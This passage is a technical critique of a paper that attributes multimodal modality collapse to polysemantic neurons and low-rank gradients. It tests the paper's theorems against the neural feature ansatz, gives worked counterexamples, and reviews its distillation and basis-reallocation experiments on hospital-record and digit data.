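Collision and interference could happen whatever made the neurons polysemantic, so the claim about gradients depends on the first three premises.

### The average gradient outer product

For a network with one output $f$ and $N$ inputs $x_i$, the AGOP is

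$$A = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \nabla f(x_i)\,\nabla f(x_i)^\top,$$

where $\nabla f(x_i)$ lists the rates at which the output changes with each entry of the input. For any direction $z$ of length one, $z^\top A z$ is the average squared rate at which the output changes along $z$. If $f(x) = 3x_1 + x_2$, for example, the gradient is $(3, 1)$ everywhere and $A$ has the rows $(9, 3)$ and $(3, 1)$. The output changes fastest along $(3, 1)$ and not at all along $(1, -3)$. For a hidden layer, the vector entering that layer takes the place of $x$.

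A low-rank AGOP doesn't by itself imply low-rank weight updates, because the AGOP and the updates use different gradients. The training gradient $G$, which updates the weights, measures how the loss changes with a layer's weights, while the AGOP measures how the output changes with the layer's inputs. For a layer with 100 neurons and 50 inputs, $G$ is a 100-by-50 matrix and the AGOP is 50-by-50.

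To connect the two, Chaudhuri and colleagues rely on a conjecture by Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines*. Their neural feature ansatz (an ansatz is an educated guess about the form of a solution) is that every layer of a trained network satisfies

$$W^\top W \propto A^s.$$

The original statement has $s = 1$, and later versions allow other powers. The matrix $W^\top W$ shows how strongly a layer amplifies each direction of its input. According to the ansatz, the directions a layer amplifies most are those to which the network's output is most sensitive.

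The experimental support is fairly strong. Radhakrishnan and colleagues trained ReLU networks with five hidden layers of 1,024 neurons on 121 classification tasks. After they subtracted the starting weights, the median correlation between the two sides was above 0.85. In networks that classified face photographs by details such as a smile or a necktie, the correlation in the first layer was at least 0.97.

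### Proofs and counterexamples

Radhakrishnan and colleagues prove the ansatz only in restricted settings, such as training on a single example, taking a single step from zero weights, or training a two-layer linear network with a fixed random output layer. Their result for ReLU networks assumes normally distributed inputs and infinitely wide later layers with fixed random weights. It also treats the weights in the backward pass as independent of those in the forward pass. None of the proofs covers an ordinary ReLU network whose layers all train together on many examples.

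In *On the Neural Feature Ansatz for Deep Neural Networks* (Tansley, Massart and Cartis, 2025), the ansatz becomes a theorem for linear networks of any depth under gradient flow. The proof uses the balance condition from the account of matrix factorisation by Arora and colleagues, which gives $W_2^\top W_2 = W_1 W_1^\top$ for two layers. The AGOP of a two-layer linear network is then

$$A = W_1^\top W_2^\top W_2 W_1 = W_1^\top W_1 W_1^\top W_1 = (W_1^\top W_1)^2,$$

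so the ansatz holds with $s = 1/2$. Repeating the substitution for $L$ layers gives $s = 1/L$. If the starting weights are not balanced, weight decay makes the difference between the two sides shrink exponentially during training.

Tansley and colleagues also give a counterexample with ReLU. The function to learn is

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2),$$

and the inputs fall equally often in each of the four combinations of signs. Two neurons can compute it exactly, one reading only $x_1$ and the other only $x_2$. Apart from rescaling, no other two-neuron network of this kind can. The weight matrix is the identity, so $W^\top W$ is also the identity. But both neurons are active on a quarter of the inputs, which gives

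$$A = \frac14\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

No positive power of this matrix is proportional to the identity, so the ansatz fails. Both neurons are monosemantic, but the leading direction of the AGOP is $(1, 1)$, an equal mixture of the two inputs, so an AGOP that mixes features is not evidence that any neuron mixes them.

Adding a third neuron with weights $(1, 1)$ and no connection to the output makes the ansatz hold exactly. This neuron is the only polysemantic one in the network, and it does not affect the predictions.

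Both matrices in the two-neuron example have rank two, so the example doesn't refute the claim about rank. Tansley and colleagues find some support for that claim in ordinary ReLU networks with two to five layers, which they trained on functions that varied along only five of 20 input directions. The first-layer weights developed roughly the same low-rank structure as the functions, and the match improved with more data. But the weights were low-rank because the task was low-rank, and five directions were enough to represent everything the network had to learn.

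A second counterexample shows that the ansatz can fail badly even after long training. In *The Features at Convergence Theorem* (Boix-Adsera, Mallinar and colleagues, 2025), a two-layer network has to learn $y = \tau x_1x_2 + x_3x_4$, where $\tau$ is small. Nearly all the training examples are the input $(1, 1, 0, 0)$. On that input, the output changes only with $x_1$ and $x_2$, so these dominate the AGOP. But the few remaining examples force the network to also learn $x_3x_4$, which takes much larger weights. After a million training steps, the cosine similarity between the AGOP and $W^\top W$ was below 0.07. The AGOP also had one dominant direction, although computing $x_3x_4$ takes two.

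Boix-Adsera and colleagues derive an alternative that must hold whenever training with weight decay $\lambda$ reaches a point where the gradient is zero:

$$W^\top W = -\frac{1}{n\lambda}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (\nabla_h \ell_i)\,h_i^\top.$$

Here $h_i$ is the layer's input for example $i$, and $\nabla_h \ell_i$ is the rate at which the loss on that example changes with that input. The formula follows from setting the gradient plus $\lambda W$ to zero and multiplying by $W^\top$. In the counterexample, the cosine similarity between the formula's two sides was 0.994. The formula also generally fits better than the ansatz in trained image classifiers, but it correlates poorly with the weights for most of training.

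Even an exact version of the ansatz would not show whether neurons share features. Consider the two layers

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \qquad\text{and}\qquad W' = \frac{1}{\sqrt2}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

If the two inputs are the features, each neuron in the first layer responds to one feature, and each neuron in the second responds to both. Yet $W^\top W$ and $W'^\top W'$ are both the identity. Rotating the neurons leaves $W^\top W$ unchanged, so it contains no information about how the layer divides features among them. Boix-Adsera and colleagues similarly note that their formula describes the input directions of the weight matrix, and that a separate formula for $WW^\top$ describes the output directions.

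### From the AGOP to the rank of the gradient

Chaudhuri and colleagues' proof of the gradient-rank premise consists of two citations: Galanti and colleagues, for the claim that each layer's rank falls with every step of SGD, and the ansatz, for the claim that each layer converges to something proportional to the AGOP.

The theorem by Galanti and colleagues is much weaker than this. It requires weight decay and only limits the approximate rank of the weights late in training, which doesn't imply that the rank falls at every step. Chaudhuri and colleagues mention weight decay when they prove the polysemantic bottleneck, but the gradient-rank lemma doesn't require it. They also don't list it in their implementation details, although the published model they build on may have been trained with it.

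The citation also doesn't support the lemma, because Galanti and colleagues derive a limit on the rank of the weights from gradients of limited rank, and the lemma requires the reverse inference. Low-rank weights don't guarantee low-rank gradients. For example, an output layer whose weights are all zero has rank zero, but its first gradient can have full rank if the inputs and errors vary enough.

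The lemma also doesn't specify the constant of proportionality between the AGOP's rank and the gradient's rank. Any two positive ranks are proportional with a suitable constant, such as 0.1 for ranks of 5 and 50, so a low-rank AGOP puts no limit on the gradient's rank.

The argument can be corrected to show that the gradient and the AGOP have the same rank under two conditions. First, full-batch training with weight decay must reach a point where the weights stop changing. The weights and the loss gradient then have the same rank, as in the account by Zangrando and colleagues. Second, the ansatz must hold exactly. The weights then have the same rank as the AGOP, because neither taking a positive power nor multiplying $W$ by its own transpose changes the rank.

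But this only holds once training has finished, so it can't explain how the neurons came to share features earlier.

### How depth selects features

The depth-rank duality comes from *DeNetDM* (Vadakkeeveetil Sreelatha, Kappiyath and colleagues, 2024), two of whose authors also wrote the later paper with Chaudhuri as lead author. It was part of a method to stop image classifiers from relying on misleading cues. The theorem concerns attributes $A_i$ of the data, such as the colour and shape of a digit, that are equally informative about the label. If attribute $i$ takes up $r_i$ dimensions, the probability that it survives to depth $d$ has an upper bound of order

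$$\rho_d\, r_i^{-d},$$

where $\rho_d$ is the effective rank of the representation at that depth. For attributes of rank 2 and 4, the bounds differ by a factor of 8 at depth three and 32 at depth five.

The theorem assumes, following Huh and colleagues and others, that networks are biased toward low rank, and doesn't explain why. It is meant to show which attributes the network will lose as a result.

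The derivation has serious gaps. In one lemma, the survival probability rises with an attribute's rank, but in the next, the same formula is used to argue that it falls. The second lemma's ratio of a higher-ranked attribute's survival probability to a lower-ranked one's is roughly $(1 + 1/r)^d$. This is greater than one, so it can't show that higher-ranked attributes are less likely to survive.

The result depends on what "survive" means. Suppose a representation has ten directions and the next layer removes two at random. An attribute that uses one direction stays intact with probability 80%, and one that uses four stays intact with probability 33%. But the four-direction attribute always keeps at least two of its directions, while the one-direction attribute disappears 20% of the time. High rank is therefore a disadvantage only if the network needs the whole attribute. Vadakkeeveetil Sreelatha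 and colleagues assume it does, reasoning that a partly learned attribute would predict the label less well.

Their experiments give better support. They used images of digits in which colour usually matched the digit but sometimes conflicted with it. In untrained networks with three to five layers, a linear classifier recovered both colour and digit less accurately as depth increased, and accuracy fell faster for the digit. They then trained a five-layer and a three-layer branch together. The table gives the test accuracy of each branch on its own.

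| Branch | Colour matches the digit | Colour conflicts with the digit |
|---|---|---|
| Five layers | 99.9% | 1.9% |
| Three layers | 88.3% | 83.2% |

The deeper branch relied almost entirely on colour and the shallower one mostly on the digit. When both branches had five layers, the results varied widely between runs. Depth clearly influenced which attribute each branch learned. The link to rank is less certain, because the researchers assumed, without measuring, that digits have a higher rank than colours. Colour was also less informative than the digit, since it sometimes gave the wrong answer.

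The duality predicts that the network drops features, not that it encodes several in the same neuron. If a deep network keeps colour and discards shape, its neurons have fewer features to represent. Modality collapse can occur without polysemantic neurons.

Radhakrishnan and colleagues observed something similar when they trained a network on photographs joined to handwritten digits. The network's first-layer weights concentrated on the digits, and it made little use of the photographs.

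### The polysemantic bottleneck

Chaudhuri and colleagues define the degree of polysemanticity $\gamma(w)$ of a part $w$ of the weight matrix as the number of features it encodes divided by its number of dimensions. Despite its name, this ratio measures superposition. The earlier layer with two features along $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$ has a degree of one, although both its neurons are polysemantic.

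Their theorem states that after $n$ steps of SGD,

$$\Big\| w - \sum_x \nabla\varphi_W(x)\,\nabla\varphi_W(x)^\top \Big\| \;\leq\; \gamma(w)^{-1/n}.$$

The sum is the AGOP without the factor $1/N$. Chaudhuri and colleagues reason that greater polysemanticity gives a tighter bound, so polysemantic parts of the weights must be closer to the AGOP. Since SGD moves the weights towards the AGOP, they conclude that it favours polysemantic neurons.

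The table shows the right-hand side for three degrees of polysemanticity.

| Training step | Degree 1 | Degree 4 | Degree 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.87 | 0.63 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.999 | 0.995 |

After the first step, the bound for a degree of 4 is a quarter of the bound for a monosemantic subspace. By step 1,000, the two are nearly equal. If the weights were converging to a polysemantic solution, the bound for that solution should tighten during training, but it loosens.

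A tighter upper bound also doesn't mean a smaller distance. If one town is at most 5 kilometres away and another at most 10, the second may still be closer. The theorem gives no lower bound on the distance for monosemantic weights, so they could be just as close to the AGOP.

In the proof, the bound comes from a chain of two inequalities:

$$\text{distance} \;\leq\; K(1-2\mu\lambda)^{nl} \;\leq\; \gamma(w)^{-1/n},$$

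where $\mu$ is the learning rate, $\lambda$ the weight decay, $l$ the number of the layer and $K$ an unspecified constant. The middle expression doesn't depend on $\gamma$ at all. If the first inequality is correct, it gives the same limit for polysemantic and monosemantic weights.

The second inequality also fails early in training, which is the only time the bound distinguishes polysemantic weights from monosemantic ones. For the first layer, with $K = 1$, a degree of 4, a learning rate of 0.1 and weight decay of 0.0005, the inequality first holds at step 118. By then the bound is 0.988, compared with 1 for monosemantic weights.

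The subtraction on the left-hand side isn't always defined, because the AGOP is a square matrix with one row and column per input, while $w$ is part of a weight matrix that can have any number of rows. The scale of the left-hand side is also arbitrary. Duplicating every training example doubles the sum in the theorem but leaves the average loss unchanged, so full-batch training would produce the same weights. The right-hand side also stays the same, so the bound cannot hold in general.

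Chaudhuri and colleagues state that the theorem assumes all features provide equal amounts of unique information about the label. They leave the case of unequal features to future work in their conclusion, but argue in an appendix that a low-rank solution follows trivially in that case. The assumption fits modality collapse poorly, because the neglected modality is often the less informative one. They also distinguish between strong and weak modalities in their own experiments. If one modality is more informative, the growth law for singular values already predicts that the network will learn it first and may neglect the other.

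The proof is also partly circular. Chaudhuri and colleagues assume that modality collapse has occurred in order to show that one combination of modalities leads to a lower-rank solution, but the theorem is supposed to help explain that collapse.

They prove a similar bound for their proposed remedy, knowledge distillation, in which the encoder of the neglected modality learns to imitate that of a surviving one. The bound is $\kappa^{-1/n}$, where $\kappa$ is again a number of features per dimension but is now held constant. It also approaches one as training continues. The two theorems therefore give no reason to expect distillation to change the results late in training, and any evidence that it reduces sharing has to come from the experiments.

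### How often neurons mix modalities

The collision premise gives a lower bound on the probability that a neuron mixes features from different modalities:

$$p \;\geq\; m(m-1)\,\frac{d_{\min}^2}{\big(\sum_i d_i\big)^2},$$

where $d_i$ is the size of the vector from encoder $i$ and $d_{\min}$ is the smallest of these sizes. Chaudhuri and colleagues describe this probability as growing quadratically with the number of modalities. If all the encoders have the same size, however, the bound simplifies to $1 - 1/m$. It is 0.5 for two modalities, 0.67 for three, 0.75 for four and 0.8 for five, so each new modality adds less than the one before.

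The bound grows quadratically only if the total size and $d_{\min}$ stay fixed as modalities are added. Even then, it can't exceed $1 - 1/m$, because the total size is at least $m$ times $d_{\min}$. Adding a modality can also lower the bound. With two encoders of size 100, the bound is 0.5. Adding a third encoder of size 10 reduces it to 0.014, although the actual share of pairs from different modalities rises from about 50% to 55%.

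The proof treats each dimension of an encoder's output as a feature and counts the pairs of features that come from different modalities. The result is the chance that two randomly chosen features come from different modalities, given that a neuron encodes both. It doesn't give the chance that a neuron is polysemantic. The calculation doesn't use weights, gradients or training steps, so it would give the same value for a fusion head whose neurons were all monosemantic.

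Training is also unlikely to combine features at random, except perhaps in the collisions at initialisation described earlier, and these don't require low-rank gradients.

### Can noise cancel a useful feature?

Chaudhuri and colleagues begin their explanation of why collisions are harmful by arguing that a neuron is more likely to mix one modality's useful features with another's noise than with the other's useful features. They assume that the useful features of different modalities are sufficiently distinct, and that noise is close to random, so it can align with almost any neuron. But a random direction in a 1,000-dimensional space typically has a cosine of only about 0.03 with any given weight vector. Noise spread over many directions can still add up, but nothing makes it align with a neuron more strongly than useful features do.

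The interference theorem then relies on "conjugate features", two features of one modality that cancel each other when they occur together. At least one of them must have some predictive value. In the formal definition, the two features' mutual information with the label must add up to zero. Mutual information is never negative, so it must be zero for both features, which contradicts the requirement that at least one is predictive.

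The proof requires the useful feature and the noise to cancel exactly on a shared neuron. Suppose the useful feature $s$ equals the label, which is $+1$ or $-1$, and the noise $\varepsilon$ is $+1$ or $-1$ at random. A neuron that computes $s + \varepsilon$ outputs 2, 0 or $-2$. An output of 2 or $-2$ determines the label, while 0 doesn't, so the best guess from this neuron is right 75% of the time. The two cancel on every example only if $\varepsilon$ always equals $-s$, but then the supposed noise predicts the label perfectly.

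The theorem also derives a zero loss gradient from the zero activation. This doesn't follow for a linear neuron, the case the proof considers, because the gradient is the error signal times the input, and both can be non-zero when the activation is zero. If the neuron starts with weights $(1, 1)$ on $s$ and $\varepsilon$ and has to predict $s$ with a squared loss, its average gradient is $(0, 2)$. Gradient descent therefore reduces the weight on the noise $\varepsilon$ and leaves the weight on $s$ unchanged. This average gradient has rank one, so low-rank updates don't prevent the network from removing noise.

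Interference is a problem when a layer merges the two signals and passes on only their sum, $s + \varepsilon$, because no later layer can then recover $s$ completely. If the layer also passes on $s - \varepsilon$, the next layer can add the two values to remove the noise, even though both neurons are polysemantic. Lasting interference therefore requires both shared neurons and too few dimensions. The most plausible part of Chaudhuri and colleagues' explanation is that the network needs the extra dimension to remove the noise.

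### A simpler argument from rank

A simpler version, which doesn't appear in their paper, keeps the central idea without relying on the AGOP. Any change to a layer's weights of rank $r$ has the form

$$\Delta W = u_1v_1^\top + u_2v_2^\top + \dots + u_rv_r^\top.$$

Every neuron's weights therefore change by a mixture of the same $r$ input directions $v_1, \dots, v_r$, and the $i$th entries of the vectors $u_k$ give the proportions for neuron $i$.

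Suppose $r = 2$, $v_1$ is an image feature and $v_2$ is a feature of a patient's record. The following matrices show two possible changes to a layer with four neurons. Each row is a neuron, and the columns give the changes along $v_1$ and $v_2$:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.8 & 0.3 \\ -0.5 & 0.9 \\ 0.2 & -0.7 \\ 0.6 & 0.4 \end{pmatrix} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

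In the first matrix, every neuron mixes both features. In the second, two neurons get one feature each and the other two get none. Both matrices have rank two. Random proportions would make the first pattern far more likely, because exact zeros are rare. But they would also produce mixing at full rank, where each neuron could combine even more features, so low rank is not what makes mixing typical.

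Low rank forces neurons to share features only if the layer has to learn more features than the rank $r$ of the weight change $\Delta W$. The changes in each neuron's response to each feature form a table with one row per neuron and one column per feature. This table is the product of $\Delta W$ and the matrix of feature directions, so its rank is at most $r$. If every neuron changed its response to at most one feature, each row would have at most one non-zero entry. The non-zero columns would then be linearly independent, so there could be at most $r$ of them. Therefore, if a change of rank $r$ affects the responses to more than $r$ features, at least one neuron must change its response to more than one feature.

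If the change has rank one and there are two features, for example, the two columns have to be multiples of each other, so every neuron that learns anything about the image feature also learns something about the record feature. The guarantee is weaker at higher ranks. If a change of rank 20 covers 100 features, 19 could still have their own neurons while the other 81 shared one.

The guarantee applies to a single update but not necessarily to a whole training run, because the accumulated change can have a higher rank than any one update. Low-rank updates force lasting overlap only if their directions repeat so much that the accumulated change also has a lower rank than the number of features. The proof also uses exact rank. A matrix with a low effective rank can have many weaker directions, which may be enough to give some features their own neurons.

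Low rank is a separate cause of sharing only when the layer has at least as many neurons as features. In a fusion head with 1,000 neurons and 300 features, each feature could have its own neuron, but if the layer's weights started at zero, an accumulated change of rank 50 would rule this out.

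## Experiments on gradient rank and shared neurons

Chaudhuri and colleagues measured losses, prediction scores and the rank of representations, but they report no gradient ranks. An appendix adds one indirect measure of how much neurons mix modalities. They did not change the rank of the weight updates or count the features that each neuron encodes, both of which a direct test of this argument would require.

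Most of the experiments use MIMIC-IV, a collection of hospital records from 180,000 patients and 431,000 admissions. The six modalities are clinical notes, laboratory values, demographics, diagnoses, procedures and medications. The model uses these to predict whether a patient will die within 90 days of discharge and whether the patient will return to hospital within 15 days. A second dataset, avMNIST, has 1,500 examples of handwritten and spoken digits. The main baseline is MUSE, a published model for patient records with missing parts.

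### Training an encoder through the fusion head

The first experiment compared two copies of the encoder for the modality that the model ended up ignoring. One copy learned only from the gradient that came back through the fusion head. The other also learned to predict the outcome by itself. The researchers then measured how well a linear classifier could predict the outcome from each copy's output.

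The copy that learned only through fusion had a higher loss, and the gap grew with the number of modalities. The same happened with GMC, a contrastive method that trains the representations of one patient's different records to resemble one another. The table gives each copy's lowest training loss with GMC.

| Modalities | Trained only through fusion | Also trained by itself |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 27.68 | 7.97 |
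| 3 | 52.90 | 6.55 |
| 4 | 91.20 | 5.33 |
| 5 | 167.30 | 9.55 |

The scale of these losses is unclear. A classifier that always gives both outcomes a probability of 50% has an average cross-entropy of only 0.69, so the figures may be sums over many patients.

Chaudhuri and colleagues attribute the gap to shared neurons in the fusion head, which they say limit the rank of the gradients that reach the encoder. But almost any explanation would predict a gap, because only the second copy is trained directly on the loss that the test measures. The growth of the gap also has a simpler explanation, which is that each added modality helps the model fit the labels and so leaves less error for the ignored encoder to learn from. If the model already assigns the correct outcome a probability of 95% based on the other modalities, the error at the output is 0.05, a tenth of what it would be at 50%, so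 the encoder's gradient is weak whatever its rank.

The results also fit the collision premise poorly. With encoders of equal size, the bound from that premise rises only from 0.5 to 0.8 between two and five modalities, while the gap in the table grows eightfold.

### The rank of the fused representation

In the second experiment, the researchers gave the neglected modality an increasing weight $\beta$ to force the model to use it. The rank of the fused representation fell as $\beta$ rose. On MIMIC-IV, the rank dropped sharply near $\beta = 4$, to below what the neglected modality's encoder reaches when trained alone.

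They repeated this with GMC and with MMVAE, a generative model that they trained on two sets of digit images.

| Model | $\beta=0$ | $\beta=2$ | $\beta=4$ | $\beta=6$ | $\beta=8$ | Encoder alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMVAE | 477 | 421 | 398 | 110 | 96 | 198 |
| GMC | 1,877 | 1,330 | 1,146 | 930 | 872 | 1,255 |

Chaudhuri and colleagues describe a sharp drop in rank around a critical point in both models. That description fits MMVAE, which loses most of its rank between weights of 4 and 6, but GMC has its largest drop between 0 and 2 and then declines gradually.

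The fused representation's rank is highest at low weights, where the model ignores the modality. The rank falls once the researchers force the modality into the representation. They attribute this to the model having to use noisy features that it has already stored in shared neurons.

Part of the fall in effective rank could come from scaling alone. Suppose two modalities each supply 100 equally strong directions, so the effective rank is 200. Multiplying one modality's output by 4 reduces the effective rank to about 165, although every neuron still encodes the same features. Scaling can't reduce the effective rank below 100, so it doesn't explain the lowest values in the table. It may not apply here, because the researchers don't specify whether the weight multiplies the encoder's output or its loss, or which measure of rank they used.

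A lower rank in the representation also doesn't show that the gradients have low rank.

### Distillation and explicit basis reallocation

The first proposed remedy is cross-modal knowledge distillation. The researchers train the neglected modality's encoder (the student) until its output for each patient resembles that of the encoder for a modality the fusion model does use (the teacher). They then put the student into the fusion model. If the model uses several modalities, the student learns from each in turn, starting with the weakest.

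The second remedy, explicit basis reallocation (EBR), adds two small networks to every encoder. The first, $h_i$, maps the encoder's output to a latent vector, and the second, $h_i^{-1}$, maps that vector back to the original size. A discriminator network, $\psi$, predicts which modality each latent vector came from.

Let $L_{\text{md}}$ be the discriminator's loss, $L_{\text{sem}}$ the loss on the medical prediction, and $g_i$ the encoder together with $h_i$. Training alternates between the two losses every ten epochs, with these updates:

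$$\psi \leftarrow \psi - \nabla L_{\text{md}}, \qquad g_i \leftarrow g_i - \nabla L_{\text{sem}} + \nabla L_{\text{md}}, \qquad h_i^{-1} \leftarrow h_i^{-1} - \nabla L_{\text{sem}}.$$

The plus sign trains the encoders against the discriminator, so the encoders learn to predict the outcome while making the latent vectors of different modalities hard to tell apart.

This can also replace missing inputs. If a patient has no laboratory values, the model takes the latent vector of the modality most similar to laboratory values and passes it through the $h_i^{-1}$ for laboratory values.

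Chaudhuri and colleagues expect both remedies to move noise into separate directions, where the fusion head can remove it. Neither remedy sets the rank of any gradient or has a loss term that rewards neurons for encoding fewer features.

### Effects on rank and prediction

Both remedies slowed the fall in rank. At $\beta = 8$, distillation raised MMVAE's rank from 96 to 270 and EBR raised it to 395. For GMC, the ranks were 872 without a remedy, 1,390 with distillation and 1,588 with EBR.

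To test predictions from incomplete records, the researchers masked each modality with a probability of 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% or 70% and averaged the results. They scored the models by AUC-ROC, the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a random patient who had the outcome than to one who didn't. Random guessing would score 0.5. EBR scored higher than MUSE on both mortality (0.8533 vs. 0.8236) and readmission (0.7030 vs. 0.6781).

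The published p-values are hard to reconcile with this design. All of them are below 0.01, and one is as low as 0.0027. With five masking rates and one result per rate, a paired Wilcoxon test can't produce a p-value below 0.031, and the unpaired version can't produce one below about 0.004. Either the tests used additional results that the researchers don't describe, or the p-values are wrong.

In another test, the researchers replaced the neglected modality's encoder in three published models. All the scores in the table are AUC-ROC.

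| Model | Mortality, original | With distillation | With EBR | Readmission, original | With distillation | With EBR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grape | 0.8837 | 0.9011 | 0.9102 | 0.7085 | 0.7231 | 0.7488 |
| M3Care | 0.8896 | 0.8950 | 0.8987 | 0.7067 | 0.7080 | 0.7296 |
| MUSE | 0.9201 | 0.9350 | 0.9380 | 0.7351 | 0.7402 | 0.7597 |

Every replacement improved the score, but distillation helped only with the right choice and order of teachers. The researchers tried five schedules for mortality prediction. Going from the weakest teacher to the strongest gave the 0.9350 in the table. The other four schedules scored between 0.8651 and 0.9196, below the 0.9201 that MUSE scored without distillation. The researchers chose the best schedule using these same scores. If distillation generally frees directions for the neglected modality, it is unclear why four of the five schedules made predictions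 worse.

The gains on avMNIST were small. With 80–95% of the audio missing, EBR raised MUSE's accuracy by 0.8 to 0.9 percentage points. In the main comparison, EBR leads MUSE by 1.0 to 1.2 points, but the EBR figures there match those for EBR with a different base model, ShaSpec. The dataset has 1,500 examples, so a gain of 0.8 points amounts to at most 12 test examples.

The researchers also added random noise to the weakest modality during training, at rates from 5% to 50%. Existing models got notably worse as the noise increased, while those with distilled or EBR encoders degraded less. This fits the idea that noise from one modality interferes with the rest. But a distilled encoder is also trained to match a teacher that receives a different, cleaner input, which could make it less sensitive to noise without any change in the fusion head's neurons.

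### Other explanations for the gains

EBR gives every encoder two extra networks with two layers each, and adds a discriminator that pushes the modalities towards a common representation. No experiment tests the extra layers without the discriminator's loss, so the gains could come from either change.

The alignment of modalities probably explains much of the improvement on incomplete records, because latent vectors that are hard to tell apart should make good substitutes for one another, whether or not the neurons in the fusion head are polysemantic. In a test with four modalities, replacing the missing modalities with zeros gave an AUC-ROC of 0.5110, and replacing them with EBR's latent vectors gave 0.7829. A model trained only on the modalities that were present reached 0.7844.

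With EBR, the fused representation more consistently resembled the representations of both the strongest and the weakest modality. Chaudhuri and colleagues take this as evidence that the model uses both. But if training has already aligned the two modalities, a fused representation based mostly on the stronger one could also resemble the weaker one.

Distillation gives the student information that the labels alone don't provide, which can make it a better encoder even without fusion. Kenneth, Khosmood and Edalat (2026), in *Mitigating Strong-Modality Collapse in Multimodal Learning via Inverted Asymmetric Fusion*, tested distilled encoders without a fusion head on video clips of humour and sarcasm. Accuracy rose by 0.88 to 6.23 percentage points, with an average of 2.44. Some of the students learned from a larger model of the same modality, so the gains aren't all comparable. They still show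 that a better score after distillation doesn't require a change in how neurons share features.

### The attempt to measure polysemantic neurons

Chaudhuri and colleagues report their only measure of polysemanticity in an appendix. They trained a small classifier on the weights of single-modality models to predict which modality each model had learned from. They then applied the classifier to the weights of a fusion head for two modalities and recorded the average cross-entropy, which was 5.66 for the original model, 2.09 with distillation and 0.59 with EBR.

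They interpret a high cross-entropy as uncertainty about which modality a neuron belongs to, but a completely uncertain classifier, which gives each modality 50%, has a cross-entropy of only 0.69. A value of 5.66 means that the classifier typically gives the supposedly correct modality a probability of about 0.35%, so it is confidently wrong. The value for EBR corresponds to about 55%, which is close to chance. If uncertainty indicates polysemantic neurons, EBR has the most ambiguous neurons of the three.

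The researchers don't specify which modality counts as correct for a neuron that takes input from both. The classifier may also work badly on fusion heads, since it was trained on a different kind of model. It also can't detect neurons that mix two features of the same modality.

The same appendix reports the variance inflation factor, which measures how well the other dimensions of a representation predict each dimension. If the others explain a share $R^2$ of a dimension's variance, its factor is $1/(1-R^2)$. With five modalities, the average factor was 4.70 for the original model, 2.68 with distillation and 1.55 with EBR, so both remedies made the dimensions less redundant.

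Polysemantic neurons are not always redundant, though. If two independent features $f_1$ and $f_2$ have equal variance, the neurons $f_1 + f_2$ and $f_1 - f_2$ are both polysemantic but uncorrelated, so their inflation factor is 1, the lowest possible value. Redundant neurons can also be monosemantic, since two copies of a monosemantic neuron have an infinite inflation factor.

### Rival accounts of modality collapse

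Several other mechanisms could make a network neglect a modality. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) cites work showing that modalities compete during joint training, so the network learns only some of them, and that different modalities overfit at different rates. The paper concludes that networks weight each modality by how well it predicts the training target. *MiMIC* (2026) lists polysemantic collisions, dataset bias and conflicting gradients as proposed causes.

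Gradients can conflict even when they have full rank. For example, if one modality's gradient is the identity matrix and another's is its negative, both have full rank and they cancel completely.

Kenneth and colleagues point to the design of the fusion step, in which each modality uses attention to draw on the others. On a dataset of humour styles, the accuracy of the text part of their model fell from 74.9% to 56.4% after fusion, even though the weaker modalities had distilled encoders. Some of the fall could come from a mismatch between the changed representation and its classifier. Here fusion harms the strongest modality, while Chaudhuri and colleagues try to explain why the weaker one disappears. Noise from a weak modality could cause both problems, but attention can mix that noise into the strong modality whatever the rank of the gradients.

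Information can also survive fusion without affecting the output. Billa (2026), in *Modality Collapse as Mismatched Decoding*, studied five language models with added speech or image encoders. Linear classifiers could predict speaker identity and object categories from the models' final layers well above chance. Billa argues that the language model can't use this information because it was trained mostly on text. Billa also calls this modality collapse, though it is a different failure from dropping a modality during training.

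In the same study, Billa trained LoRA adapters, which keep the total weight change low-rank, to recognise emotions in speech. Accuracy rose from 17.3% to 61.8%, and the training did not affect other attributes. At least in this case, a low-rank change was enough to make a neglected feature usable.

Later work by Kim, Kokilepersaud and colleagues (2025), in *Countering Multi-modal Representation Collapse through Rank-targeted Fusion*, gives partial support to the idea that low rank harms fusion. They combine colour video with depth video, which records distances, to predict what a person will do next. Their method finds the channels that contribute least to a modality's main directions and blends each with the matching channel of the other modality:

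$$x'_c = \alpha_c x_c + (1-\alpha_c)y_c.$$

The effective rank of both representations rose, and the full system outperformed earlier methods by up to 3.74%. But whenever $\alpha_c$ is strictly between 0 and 1, the new channel contains both modalities. A higher rank can therefore come with more mixing, whereas Chaudhuri and colleagues expect less mixing.

### Weight decay and superposition

Varying weight decay could test whether low rank makes features share neurons outside fusion models. Galanti and colleagues found that stronger weight decay lowers the rank of a network's weights, so if low rank does cause sharing, stronger decay should lead to more of it.

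Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, found that stronger weight decay reduces superposition. They used a version of the toy model by Elhage and colleagues with 1,000 features, some much more common than others, and between 10 and 100 hidden dimensions. They varied the decay strength from −1 to 1, where negative values push the vector for each feature towards length one. They counted a feature as represented if its vector was longer than 0.5.

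With little or negative weight decay, the model represented nearly all the features, but with strong decay it represented only about as many features as it had dimensions. In a model with 39 dimensions, this reduced the number of features per dimension from about 26 to about one. Chaudhuri and colleagues call this ratio the degree of polysemanticity, so by their definition, weight decay lowers polysemanticity.

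This is likely because decay shrinks every vector at each step, while a rare feature seldom produces a gradient that could restore its vector. Weak features then vanish instead of sharing space. A weak modality could disappear in the same way.

These results undermine the simple claim that weight decay lowers rank and low rank makes neurons polysemantic, but they don't refute the narrower argument from rank. That argument applies when a layer keeps more features than its rank, but strong decay removes the extra features. Liu and colleagues also varied weight decay rather than the rank of the gradient. Their hidden layer has no non-linear function, so overlapping directions in it don't correspond to particular shared neurons.

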